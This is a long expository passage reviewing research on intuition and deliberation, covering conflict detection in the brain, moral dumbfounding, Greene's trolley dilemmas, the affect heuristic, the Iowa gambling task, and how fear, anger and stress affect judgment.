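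A general talent for following instructions can't explain this, because it would have helped the more able students with both kinds of judgment. But these students may just have picked up more of the superficial cues to validity that Ghasemi and colleagues identified, so the experiment doesn't show that they have an intuitive grasp of logic.

Schooling could explain why people with higher cognitive ability give better first answers. In *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school*, Petrova (2026) reports a two-response experiment in which Laura Charbit and colleagues gave base-rate problems to more than 300 French students. The 17-year-olds gave more correct first answers than the 12-year-olds, and only the older group improved with extra time. Cognitive ability mainly predicted which 17-year-olds would correct a wrong answer, but it didn't predict success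 at either stage among the 12-year-olds.

De Neys's idea that practice makes correct intuitions automatic could explain the change between adolescence and adulthood. But this remains a guess, because Charbit and colleagues compared students of different ages rather than following the same students as they grew up. The idea does fit a result from Charbit, Boissin and De Neys (2024), who gave 100 adults visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests and found that solving them mostly required deliberation. A person could therefore be good at deliberating and, partly for that reason, need to do less of it on familiar problems.

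### Conflict in the brain

Brain measurements could help show whether people who give a biased answer have noticed that something is wrong. In *Smarter Than We Think*, De Neys, Vartanian and Goel (2008) scanned people's brains while they solved versions of the lawyer-engineer problem. The study focused on the anterior cingulate, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the lateral prefrontal cortex, toward the sides. Earlier research had associated the first with detecting conflict and the second with holding back a response.

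The brain area associated with conflict was active even when people followed the stereotype, while the area associated with holding back a response was active specifically when they avoided it. De Neys and colleagues concluded that people who neglect base rates detect the conflict but fail to suppress the stereotype.

This kind of scan measures changes in blood oxygen, which peak several seconds after nerve cells become active, so it is hard to tell whether people noticed the conflict before or after they answered. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp and can track changes each millisecond, but it is worse at showing where in the brain they come from.

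Bago, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and slow thinking*, used EEG to compare base-rate problems in which the stereotype and the numbers matched with problems in which they conflicted. Two brain waves, the N2 and the P3, were larger when they conflicted. The N2 typically peaks 200 to 350 milliseconds after people see something, and the P3 usually follows within the next few hundred milliseconds. That leaves little time for deliberate calculation, so Bago and colleagues concluded that people can process base rates quickly, without System 2.

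The waves show that the brain responds differently to the two kinds of problem, but not that it has worked out the right answer. Both waves also tend to be larger when people see something unexpected. Someone who reads that a group is almost all accountants, and that one member is "funny", might be surprised by the combination without knowing which profession is more likely. Early surprise could still prompt someone to think again, but it would be a much simpler signal than a correct intuition.

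### From brain areas to mental processes

The interpretation of the brain scans has a similar weakness. It infers a mental process from an active brain area, which neuroscientists call reverse inference, and this is also a base-rate problem. Suppose the anterior cingulate is active in 80 percent of tasks in which people detect a conflict and in 50 percent of tasks in which they don't. If detection had a 50 percent chance beforehand, activity raises the odds of detection to 1.6 to 1 (0.8 ÷ 0.5), a probability of only about 62 percent.

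The real percentages are unknown, but the anterior cingulate is active in many situations. In *Neural activity predicts attitude change in cognitive dissonance*, people lay in an uncomfortable scanner and argued that the experience was pleasant. Part of the anterior cingulate became active, and the strength of this activity predicted how much their attitudes later changed. They were experiencing a kind of conflict, but they weren't noticing an error in probability. Activity in the same area during a base-rate problem could reflect doubt about the answer, surprise, or a harder question.

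De Neys and colleagues' argument is stronger than many reverse inferences because they chose the two areas in advance and found different patterns in them. Activity in the second area still has more than one possible explanation, since people who avoid the stereotype may be suppressing it, keeping the numbers in mind, or comparing two answers. If De Neys is right that correct answers often come to mind first, some of these people had little to suppress.

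No pair of brain areas corresponds to System 1 and System 2. Different Type 1 processes use different combinations of areas for vision, language and memory. Working memory depends on a network of frontal and parietal areas, but people also use parts of that network for tasks that take little effort. The anterior cingulate doesn't clearly belong to either system, because the conflict detection associated with it might be automatic or might be the beginning of deliberation. Greene's brain scans of people considering moral dilemmas are hard to interpret for the same reason.

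Disrupting a brain area would test what it does better than recording its activity. Researchers can briefly disrupt activity near the surface of the brain with magnetic pulses. If disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex made people follow stereotypes more often, while their confidence still fell on conflict problems, that would support the idea that noticing a conflict and resisting the tempting answer are separate processes.

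## Moral judgment: Haidt's elephant and rider, and Greene's dilemmas

Unlike conflict problems such as the bat and ball, moral questions often have no correct answer that nearly everyone accepts once someone explains it. Psychologists who study them have therefore mostly asked whether people reason their way to a moral judgment or judge first and find reasons later. For much of the twentieth century, they assumed that reasoning came first. Lawrence Kohlberg, who led the field, asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and graded how sophisticated their reasons were.

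The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, argued that people usually make a moral judgment first and reason about it afterward. The paper opens with a story about Julie and Mark, a college-age brother and sister who sleep together once on vacation. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. Most people immediately say this was wrong, then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, until they remember the contraception. They say the pair will suffer emotionally, though in the story nobody does. Many end up saying they can't explain it but just know it's wrong.

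### The social intuitionist model

Haidt's social intuitionist model describes six links between moral intuition and moral reasoning. A moral intuition is a judgment of good or bad that comes to mind suddenly, without any awareness of weighing evidence. Moral reasoning is conscious, takes effort and has several steps.

1. Intuitive judgment: Anna feels at once that Robert behaved badly.
2. Post hoc reasoning: Anna searches for arguments that support the judgment she has already made.
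3. Reasoned persuasion: She gives these arguments to Ben. If they work, Haidt thinks, it is because they trigger a new intuition in Ben, not because they are logically compelling.
4. Social persuasion: Ben may turn against Robert just because his friends have, without hearing any argument.
5. Reasoned judgment: Anna overrides her intuition by logic alone. Haidt expects this to be rare and to happen mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare. A strong intuition may survive, so that Anna says one thing and still feels another.
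6. Private reflection: Anna imagines the event from Robert's side and feels some sympathy for him. She now has two competing intuitions, and either follows the stronger one or applies a rule to choose between them.

Haidt thinks the first four links account for most moral judgment. In his model, a person's reasoning changes other people's minds more often than their own. On their own, people reason like a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge seeking the truth. This is closer to what Wason and Evans concluded from the four-card task, that a quick process makes the choice and a slow one justifies it. In the default-interventionist account, by contrast, slow thinking sometimes corrects the first answer.

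Haidt writes that intuition and reasoning are both forms of cognition, and that a moral intuition includes a feeling but is not only a feeling, though popular summaries often turn his model into a contest between emotion and reason. The model also doesn't imply that people should trust their intuitions. Haidt cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron showing that following moral intuitions often leads to bad public policy.

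Much of the evidence in the 2001 paper comes from research on topics other than moral judgment, and Haidt presents the model as plausible, not established. In one experiment from the 1960s, people took electric shocks after swallowing a fake pill. Those told that the pill would cause a pounding heart and similar symptoms tolerated four times as much shock as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for what they felt. Most of them denied having thought about the pill. One suggested that he had got used to shocks by building radios as a teenager. People can invent reasons without knowing it, but the experiment doesn't show how often they do so when they judge right and wrong.

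### The elephant and the rider

In *The Happiness Hypothesis* (2006), a book for general readers, Haidt compared the divided mind to a rider on an elephant. The rider is conscious reasoning, and the elephant is everything automatic, including gut feelings, habits and intuitions. The rider can steer only when the elephant has no strong wishes of its own. Haidt thought of the image while wondering at his own weakness of will, a problem that had also occupied Aristotle.

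By the time of Haidt's *The Righteous Mind* (2012), the rider had become mainly the elephant's servant. It can look further ahead than the elephant and learn new skills, but much of its work is to act as a spokesman, defending whatever the elephant has just done. Haidt chose an elephant over a horse partly because elephants are smarter, and he wanted the animal to represent a great deal of intelligent processing as well as emotion.

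Plato's charioteer also struggles with a strong animal, but he has a goal of his own because he has seen true justice and beauty, and the soul is in good order when he rules. Haidt's rider has no such knowledge and mostly argues for what the elephant wants. He is more like Hume's reason, the slave of the passions, or Freud's rider, who guides the horse where it already wants to go. Plato was also describing how a soul should be governed, while Haidt was describing how he thinks most minds work. A follower of Plato could therefore accept that most riders serve their elephants and blame this on their upbringing.

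### Moral dumbfounding

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from interviews about Julie and Mark and similar stories. In 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described interviews with about 30 University of Virginia students in a manuscript that never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. An interviewer argued with each student, pointing out that nobody in the story came to harm. At first 20 percent of the students said the siblings' behavior was OK, and by the end 32 percent did. Many of those who still condemned it seemed to have run out of arguments. Haidt and colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, meaning that a person stubbornly keeps a moral judgment while puzzled at having no reasons for it.

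The 68 percent includes everyone who kept condemning the siblings, whether or not they had reasons. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), the psychologist Cillian McHugh and colleagues repeated the interviews with four stories and stricter measures. People admitted they had no reason 17 percent of the time, and another 9 percent of the time they offered only a declaration such as "it's just wrong".

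Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that people did have reasons for their judgments but that the interview discouraged them from using those reasons. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that no one close to them would suffer bad consequences (20). Someone who doesn't believe that an act was harmless has an ordinary reason to condemn it. People can also object to the risk, as they would with a drunk driver who happened to get home safely.

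Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 students much as Haidt had. Of the 21 who condemned the siblings, none changed their minds when the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Fifteen chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said they couldn't believe that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

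In a last study, of 53 students, a person counted as dumbfounded only if they believed that the siblings had done no harm, held that breaking a moral norm is acceptable if nobody suffers, and condemned the siblings anyway. Fourteen students met the first two conditions, and four of those condemned the siblings. After interviews about the inconsistency, only one still counted as dumbfounded.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues replied in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that it led to the judgment. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. John adds that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded, and Pat says, "Yeah exactly!" Pat has endorsed a reason that played no part in the decision. In the researchers' largest study, 125 of 502 people said there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark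 did, but 66 of these 125 had given answers that Royzman and colleagues would have counted as a reason to condemn it.

How many people count as dumbfounded therefore depends on whom researchers exclude for having a reason. In this study, people counted as dumbfounded if they chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason".

| People excluded | People left | Dumbfounded | Share of all 502 |
|---|---|---|---|
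| Nobody | 502 | 88 | 17.5% |
| Anyone who endorsed a reason about harm or norms | 84 | 9 | 1.8% |
| Only those who also gave that reason in their own words | 294 | 52 | 10.4% |
| As above, but a reason about harm counts only if the person applied it to boxing and contact sports too | 345 | 69 | 13.7% |

With Royzman and colleagues' rule, the share is 1.8 percent, almost the same as their one in 53. The two teams' results agree, but the teams disagree about what counts as having a reason. The boxing test seems too strict, because someone can think that incest would damage a family without objecting to a sport in which two adults accept the risk of a broken nose. But the rule in the second row is too loose, since some people endorsed a reason to condemn and then didn't condemn. True dumbfounding probably exists, but at a much lower rate than the early interviews suggested.

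Moral dumbfounding also occurs outside the United States and in response to stories that don't involve incest. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that 38 percent of 123 Chinese students were dumbfounded by a story about a laboratory assistant who eats part of a donated body. Among 181 Indian participants, 18 percent were dumbfounded by the incest story about Julie and Mark, and 26 percent by a story in which someone pushes a man off a bridge to save five others. These figures don't account for reasons that people had but didn't give.

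It is harder to tell whether beliefs about harm come before the judgment. Kurt Gray and colleagues found in 2014 that people automatically see harm in acts that supposedly have no victim. Royzman and colleagues' participants might have decided that the siblings had acted wrongly and then inferred that they would suffer for it. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that such people would still have reasons, so they wouldn't be dumbfounded. This is a good defense of their claim about dumbfounding, but it doesn't refute Haidt's model, in which people usually find reasons after they have judged.

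### Disgust from an unrelated source

If a flash of feeling causes moral judgments, an incidental emotion (one with an unrelated source) might influence them too. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel disgust when they read an ordinary word, such as "often". These people judged wrongdoing more harshly when the description contained the word. Some condemned a student council member who was only choosing discussion topics that would interest people. In 2008, Simone Schnall, Haidt and colleagues reported that a foul smell or a dirty desk could also make judgments harsher.

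In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished experiments of this kind. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, so about 54 percent of disgusted people were harsher than the average person in the comparison group. After Landy and Goodwin corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate was −0.01, practically zero.

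Disgusting tastes and smells had seemed to make moral judgments harsher than disgusting pictures or memories did. But in 2020, Eric Ghelfi and colleagues repeated an experiment in which 57 people had judged wrongdoing after a bitter, sweet or neutral drink. With 1,137 people in 11 samples, they found no reliable sign that the bitter drink made judgments harsher.

These results rule out any large effect of disgust from unrelated sources, but disgust at the act itself could still matter, and the evidence on this conflicts. Haidt reports that when he and colleagues questioned Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, people's judgments depended more on whether they would be bothered to witness the act than on whether they thought it did harm. In Royzman and colleagues' study, students who felt more disgust at Julie and Mark were more likely to condemn them. Disgust no longer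 clearly predicted condemnation once the researchers accounted for beliefs about the siblings' relationship, but the sample of 53 students is too small to settle the question.

### Reasoning that shapes later intuitions

David Pizarro and Paul Bloom objected to Haidt in 2003 that a quick intuition may be the product of earlier reasoning. Someone who gives up meat after reading arguments about farm animals may, years later, find the smell of bacon repellent. The reaction is immediate, but the person wouldn't have it without the arguments. People can also choose what to expose themselves to, knowing that it will change how they feel.

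The objection affects how we should read one of the better experiments on dumbfounding. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) reports that among 1,686 people, mental load reduced reason-giving and made dumbfounding more common, but didn't change people's judgments. Haidt's model predicts this result if judgments come from intuition and only the justifications need working memory. But the same result would occur if people had reasoned their way to a view long ago and couldn't recall the argument while keeping something else in mind.

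Haidt replied that such reasoning does occur, as the fifth and sixth links allow, but doubted that it explains more than a small share of everyday moral judgments. In his view, people mostly acquire new intuitions from each other. The dispute is therefore about how often private reasoning shapes intuitions. Nobody has measured this, because it would require tracking people's private reasoning over many years. McHugh and colleagues suggest that both sides may be right about different topics. People who repeatedly apply a rule can come to apply it automatically. But people learn that a taboo act is wrong without ever discussing why, so they have no reasons to give when an interviewer asks.

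Reasoning can also work faster than Haidt's model suggests. In 2012, Joseph Paxton and colleagues gave people either a strong or a weak argument in defense of Julie and Mark. The strong argument made people more lenient than the weak one when they had to wait two minutes before judging, but the quality of the argument made little difference when they answered immediately. Haidt discusses the experiment in *The Righteous Mind* and accepts that the elephant is sometimes open to reason. The arguments came from someone else, so the experiment didn't test private reasoning.

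### Greene's theory

Joshua Greene gives deliberation a larger role than Haidt does. His theory is meant to explain why people respond differently to two dilemmas. In the first, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can hit a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of hitting the switch but not of pushing the man, although either action would kill one person and save five.

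Greene argues that people judge the two cases differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off a strong emotional response and the thought of flipping a switch doesn't. When people deliberate, they count the lives. In the footbridge case they usually follow the emotion, and those who approve of pushing have overridden it. Researchers call a judgment that favors the best overall outcome "utilitarian" and one that follows a rule or respects a right "deontological". On Greene's account, System 1 typically produces the deontological judgment and System 2 the utilitarian one. If so, utilitarian judgments should take longer to reach and be rarer under deadlines or mental load.

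The first evidence came from brain scans that Greene and colleagues published in 2001, with nine people in each of two experiments. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) reports that dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in areas that researchers then associated with emotion, while dilemmas like the switch produced more in areas associated with working memory. People also took longer to approve of harm in cases like the footbridge, as if they had to overcome something first.

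Quinlan and Cohen point out that the scans compare dilemmas rather than answers, so they don't show that people who would push the man were using different brain areas from people who wouldn't. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalyzed the response-time data in 2009 and found that the difference disappeared when they excluded a few dilemmas in which almost everyone had quickly rejected the harm.

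### Testing it with load and deadlines

In 2008, Greene and colleagues gave 82 students dilemmas like the footbridge. Some had to watch a stream of digits at the same time and respond whenever they saw a 5. The digit task slowed utilitarian judgments by about three-quarters of a second and didn't slow the others, but it didn't make utilitarian judgments less common. The students had no deadline, so perhaps they made up for the distraction by taking longer. Still, if people need to deliberate to reach a judgment, some should fail to reach it when deliberating is harder.

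Some later experiments did find fewer utilitarian judgments under load, as *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* reports. One of them, by Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski, dealt with an ambiguity in the usual method. People who refuse to push the man may be strongly opposed to harming him, or may just not care much about the other five. Conway and Gawronski therefore added dilemmas in which the harm would not serve the greater good, so that both kinds of concern count against it. Let U be the probability that concern for outcomes decides the answer, and D the probability that a rule against harm decides it when concern for outcomes doesn't. Then

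refusals when harm does more good = (1 − U) × D

refusals when harm does less good = U + (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the first line from the second gives U. If people refuse in 50 percent of the first kind of dilemma and 80 percent of the second, U is 0.30 and D is 0.50 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.71. Conway and Gawronski found that load lowered U but not D, as Greene's theory predicts, though they tested only 56 students. Quinlan and Cohen object that the equations are valid only if people who weigh outcomes always choose to save more lives and never make a mistake in doing so.

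The larger body of evidence is less favorable to Greene. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction on moral judgments* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicts but was not statistically significant. It was also not significant in dilemmas like the footbridge, or in the 12 studies that allowed an analysis like Conway and Gawronski's. Some of the studies used ego depletion, which may not hinder deliberation, so the average could hide a small effect of the better methods. But one of the largest experiments on time pressure, in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, had more than 1,100 participants and found no sign of the predicted effect. People made utilitarian judgments in 48.6 percent of dilemmas when they had to hurry and 45.3 percent when they had to wait.

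Deliberation may even favor rules. A study described in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) found that thinking about the reasons for a choice made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

### Response times and first answers

Slow utilitarian judgments have another possible explanation, which is that people take longer over any answer that is unusual for them. Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay allowed for this in a 2017 meta-analysis. They gave each person a score A for their tendency to make utilitarian judgments, and each dilemma a score R for how strongly it encourages refusal. The probability of a utilitarian judgment is then

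P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A − R)))

For someone with A = 1 facing a dilemma with R = 3, P is about 12 percent. If this person makes a utilitarian judgment slowly, that may be only because the answer is rare. When A equals R, P is 50 percent, so neither answer is unusual. If people reach utilitarian judgments by correcting an earlier intuition, these judgments should still take longer at this point. Baron and Gürçay found no overall difference in response time there across 26 data sets.

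Bago and De Neys tested the order of the two judgments more directly in *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), with four two-response studies. Of the people who made a utilitarian judgment after deliberating, more than 70 percent had already made it in their first response. As with the bat-and-ball problem, it is hard to be sure that a deadline prevented all deliberation, particularly since a dilemma takes a while to read. But the result is not very surprising, because people don't need working memory to see that five is more than one.

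Bago and De Neys conclude that people have intuitions on both sides of a dilemma and that their judgment depends on how strong each intuition is. Their account keeps Greene's idea that people feel torn between preventing deaths and not causing one, but drops the claim that one side is fast and the other slow, which the load and response-time experiments hadn't supported well either.

### Why neither answer counts as an error

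People on both sides accept the arithmetic that shows the ball costs 5 cents, but they share no such standard for the footbridge dilemma. A utilitarian thinks pushing the man is right because fewer people die. A follower of Immanuel Kant thinks it is wrong to use a person merely as a means, even to save others. A researcher who scores refusal to push the man as a bias has therefore assumed that the utilitarian is correct.

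Greene has argued that the experiments can help to settle the dispute. If people object to pushing a man but not to hitting a switch, their intuition may be responding to physical contact. Greene holds that physical contact makes no moral difference, so we should give the intuition less weight. In 2009, the philosopher Selim Berker replied that the argument depends entirely on its claim about contact, which is a moral claim that no brain scan or response time could establish. Someone who thinks that using a man's body to stop a trolley is worse than diverting the trolley toward him can also say that the intuition responds to that difference, whether it arrives quickly or slowly.

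We can also infer little from a choice about how the person made it. Quinlan and Cohen point out that if answers split evenly, half the people might be weighing outcomes and half following rules, but everyone might also be answering at random, or trying to weigh outcomes and getting it wrong half the time. Someone might refuse to push because they doubt that a man's body could stop a trolley, which is a judgment about consequences. Someone else might approve because they don't much mind people getting hurt. In 2011, Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro found that people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to approve of such sacrifices.

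Researchers can still test whether people are consistent. In six studies with 719 people, *Moral preference reversals* compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly to save a few. When people rated only one case, they judged the direct killing more harshly. When they saw both together, they judged the indirect killing more harshly, presumably because the difference in lives saved was now obvious. The two rankings can't both be right, but consistency alone doesn't determine which one to give up.

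## Experiments on emotion, stress and motivated reasoning

In Greene's theory, emotion supplies one answer to a moral dilemma and deliberation another. A more general idea is that emotion makes people reason badly by weakening deliberation. If so, emotion should act like a deadline or a mental load, and upset people should make more errors, mainly on conflict problems. But emotion could also change what people notice or want, or give them useful information.

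How an emotion affects reasoning may depend heavily on what the emotion is about. A patient may dread a side effect of the drug she is considering. An investor may judge a stock while still angry about a parking ticket, an emotion called incidental because it is unrelated to the judgment. A student may take a test just after a humiliating interview. A voter reading crime statistics may want them to favor one side.

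### The affect heuristic

In *Affect Risk and Decision Making*, Paul Slovic and colleagues contrast risk as analysis, in which people work out chances and consequences, with risk as feelings, in which they react to a danger quickly and intuitively. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people often judge a technology by their overall good or bad feeling about it. This is a form of attribute substitution, in which people answer the easier question "How do I feel about it?" instead of a harder one.

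The idea explains why people tend to rate more beneficial things as less risky. They see vaccines, for example, as very beneficial and not very risky, and food additives as the reverse. This pattern is puzzling because things that are both dangerous and useless tend to get banned, so among the things people still use, risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all. Someone who bases both ratings on a single feeling would rate things this way.

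If the feeling is a shortcut, people should rely on it more when they are short of time. Finucane and colleagues had 54 Australian students rate the risk and benefit of 23 items, including cars and chemical plants. About half of the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, after which the computer beeped until they answered. When two items with extreme ratings were left out, the average student's correlation between risk and benefit was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference fell just short of significance even in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.11.

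Comparing students with one another gave a clearer result. Under time pressure, students who thought alcohol was riskier strongly tended to think it was less beneficial (a correlation of −0.71). Without time pressure, there was almost no relationship (0.07). The correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items.

Students under the deadline spent about 4.4 seconds on each risk rating, only about a second less than the 5.5 seconds or so the others spent. Finucane and colleagues expected a deadline to work in two ways, by leaving less capacity for analysis and by making people more aroused, so that their feelings stood out more. The experiment can't separate these effects, so it can't show whether the deadline weakened deliberation or strengthened emotion.

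In a second experiment, they gave people information about only one of the two qualities and checked whether their judgment of the other changed. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. People rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a 10-point scale, read a short text, and rated them again.

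| What the text described | Predicted change in the other rating | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk rises | −0.14 |

The first three results match the prediction, but the last does not. Perhaps news that something is useless arouses little feeling, or people know that useless things are rarely dangerous. Efendic and colleagues stress that neither experiment shows that feeling causes the link. People may just take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Efendic and colleagues also did not repeat the time-pressure experiment, so their result does not test whether hurrying strengthens the link.

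One cognitive explanation for the negative correlation between perceived risks and benefits is that people who rate both adjust the second rating to fit the first. This looks less likely after a Swedish survey by Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, in which separate groups rated the risks and the benefits of 64 activities. The correlation between the groups' average ratings was −0.86, almost the same as the −0.85 in a group that rated both.

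### Dread and probability

Strong feelings about an outcome can make people give less attention to how likely it is. In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful electric shock. When the chance rose from 1 to 99 percent, the typical payment rose from $1 to $18 for the loss, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock.

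Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, studied the same difference with drugs and money. Suppose a patient would pay €100 to avoid hallucinations and €30 to avoid fatigue. One drug has a 10 percent chance of causing hallucinations, and another has a 60 percent chance of causing fatigue. Multiplying each amount by the probability of the side effect gives €10 for the first drug and €18 for the second, so the first is the better choice. A patient who considers only which side effect would feel worse will choose the second.

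If dread leads people to the simpler method by using up working memory, time pressure should make them use that method even more often. *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* (Philips, Pachur and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 153 Belgian students. Each student put a price on avoiding each of 12 side effects, then made 30 choices between drugs and 30 matching choices between possible losses of money. One group took its time and the other answered as fast as possible.

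In both groups, about 61 percent of students ignored probabilities when they chose between drugs, but most weighed them when they chose between sums of money. Philips and colleagues conclude that dread does not work by taking up mental capacity. They suggest that people may be trying to avoid regret, or that a frightening outcome draws attention away from the numbers.

The result is evidence against treating dread as a kind of mental load, but the time pressure was mild. The typical decision took 3 seconds instead of 4.8. Hurrying had no detectable effect on how students chose between sums of money either, so it may not have put much strain on their emotional decisions. It is also easier to multiply a probability by €40 than by a side effect such as insomnia, although Philips and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found the gap even when students saw their own prices next to the side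 effects.

### The Iowa gambling task

Feelings about the options can also help people make good decisions. The neurologist Antonio Damasio treated patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, who did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions about work and money. He proposed the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that people learn from experience to associate bodily feelings with the outcomes they imagine. These feelings lead them to avoid or favor an option before they have analyzed it. On this account, people who lose such feelings make worse decisions, even if their reasoning is intact.

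In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the patients with a card game, now called the Iowa gambling task. Players draw 100 cards from four decks in any order. They win some play money with every card, but some cards also carry a loss.

| | Won per 10 cards | Lost per 10 cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bad decks | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| Two good decks | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

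Healthy players start by favoring the bad decks, which pay more per card, and gradually move to the good ones. The patients mostly kept drawing from the bad decks.

Three years later, the researchers measured how much players sweated just before each choice and stopped the game at intervals to ask what they knew. Ten healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat more when about to draw from one, before they could say what was wrong with those decks. Six patients showed no such rise in sweating, and some of them kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

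If feeling guides people correctly before they know why, emotion should not be seen mainly as a source of error. But the evidence that it does so depends on how well the researchers measured what players knew, and they had asked general questions, such as what the player thought was going on in the game. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task with more specific questions, asking players to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. Players who chose well could nearly always report knowledge that favored the good decks, and many knew which decks were better before they began to favor them in their choices.

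Maia and McClelland's result removes the best evidence that the body reacts to the bad decks before people know they are bad. Feelings could still help people act on what they know, which would explain why some patients understood the game but played badly. But those patients may instead have had trouble changing a learned preference. The bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players have to unlearn a good first impression. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with the same kind of brain damage then did about as well as healthy people.

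The meaning of the sweating is uncertain too. In 2002, Ingrid Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses, and players sweated more before choosing from them. The sweating may reflect the size of the possible win or loss on the next card rather than whether the deck is bad.

### Fear and anger

Incidental emotions are unrelated to the decision, so any effect they have on it is easier to call a mistake. Many earlier studies compared good moods with bad ones. In *Beyond Valence*, Lerner and Keltner (2000) argued that this comparison is too coarse because unpleasant emotions differ from each other. Fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and out of one's control, while an angry person tends to feel sure of what happened and able to do something about it.

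These differences between fear and anger lead to opposite predictions about risk. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner report that fearful people made pessimistic estimates and avoided gambles, while angry people made optimistic estimates and accepted them. This held both for people who were often afraid or angry and for people the researchers had made afraid or angry. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Feelings of certainty and control helped explain the differences.

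After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Lerner and colleagues tested the same idea on 973 Americans in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. Fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, and anger did the opposite. The emotions also affected estimates of risks unrelated to terrorism, such as catching the flu. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80 percent of that gap.

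These results are hard to explain if passion simply gets in the way of reason. A deadline should push everyone toward the same tempting answer, but fear and anger push people toward different ones. The simple view might still hold if each emotion supplies its own quick answer and both make people less likely to check it. But the error would then depend on which emotion a person feels, and knowing only that someone is "emotional" would tell us almost nothing about which mistake to expect. Plato had already noticed that passions can conflict, as when Leontius's anger opposes his wish to look at the corpses.

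The results also don't show that fear or anger made people less accurate. Fear may make someone who already overestimates the risk of terrorism less accurate, while anger may make the same person more accurate. But neither emotion is evidence about the flu, so at least some of their influence is hard to justify. Lerner and Keltner also report that making people aware of how they are judging a risk can weaken the effect, which suggests that deliberation can sometimes correct it.

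### Acute stress

Researchers can produce stress more reliably than most emotions, by asking people to give a speech to unfriendly judges or hold a hand in ice water. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, combined 51 studies of 2,486 people who did mental tasks after stress of this kind. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and negative values mean that stress made performance worse.

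| Ability | Effect of stress |
|---|---|
| Working memory, all tasks | −0.20 |
| Working memory, demanding tasks only | −0.30 |
| Working memory, easier tasks only | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Switching between rules | −0.30 |
| Ignoring distracting information | −0.21 |
| Holding back an action | +0.30 |

The effects on working memory resemble those of a mild mental load. An effect of −0.20 means that about 58 percent of unstressed people do better than the average stressed person. But stress improved people's ability to stop an action they were about to take, such as pressing a button, an improvement that a general weakening of System 2 doesn't explain. Shields and colleagues mention the theory that stress redirects limited mental resources toward the immediate threat and away from other tasks.

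The improvement is less certain than the harm to working memory. Dang (2017), in a commentary on the meta-analysis, argued that Shields and colleagues had put several tasks in the wrong categories. Shields (2017) replied that the categories were based on earlier research. The result for switching between rules comes from only six studies.

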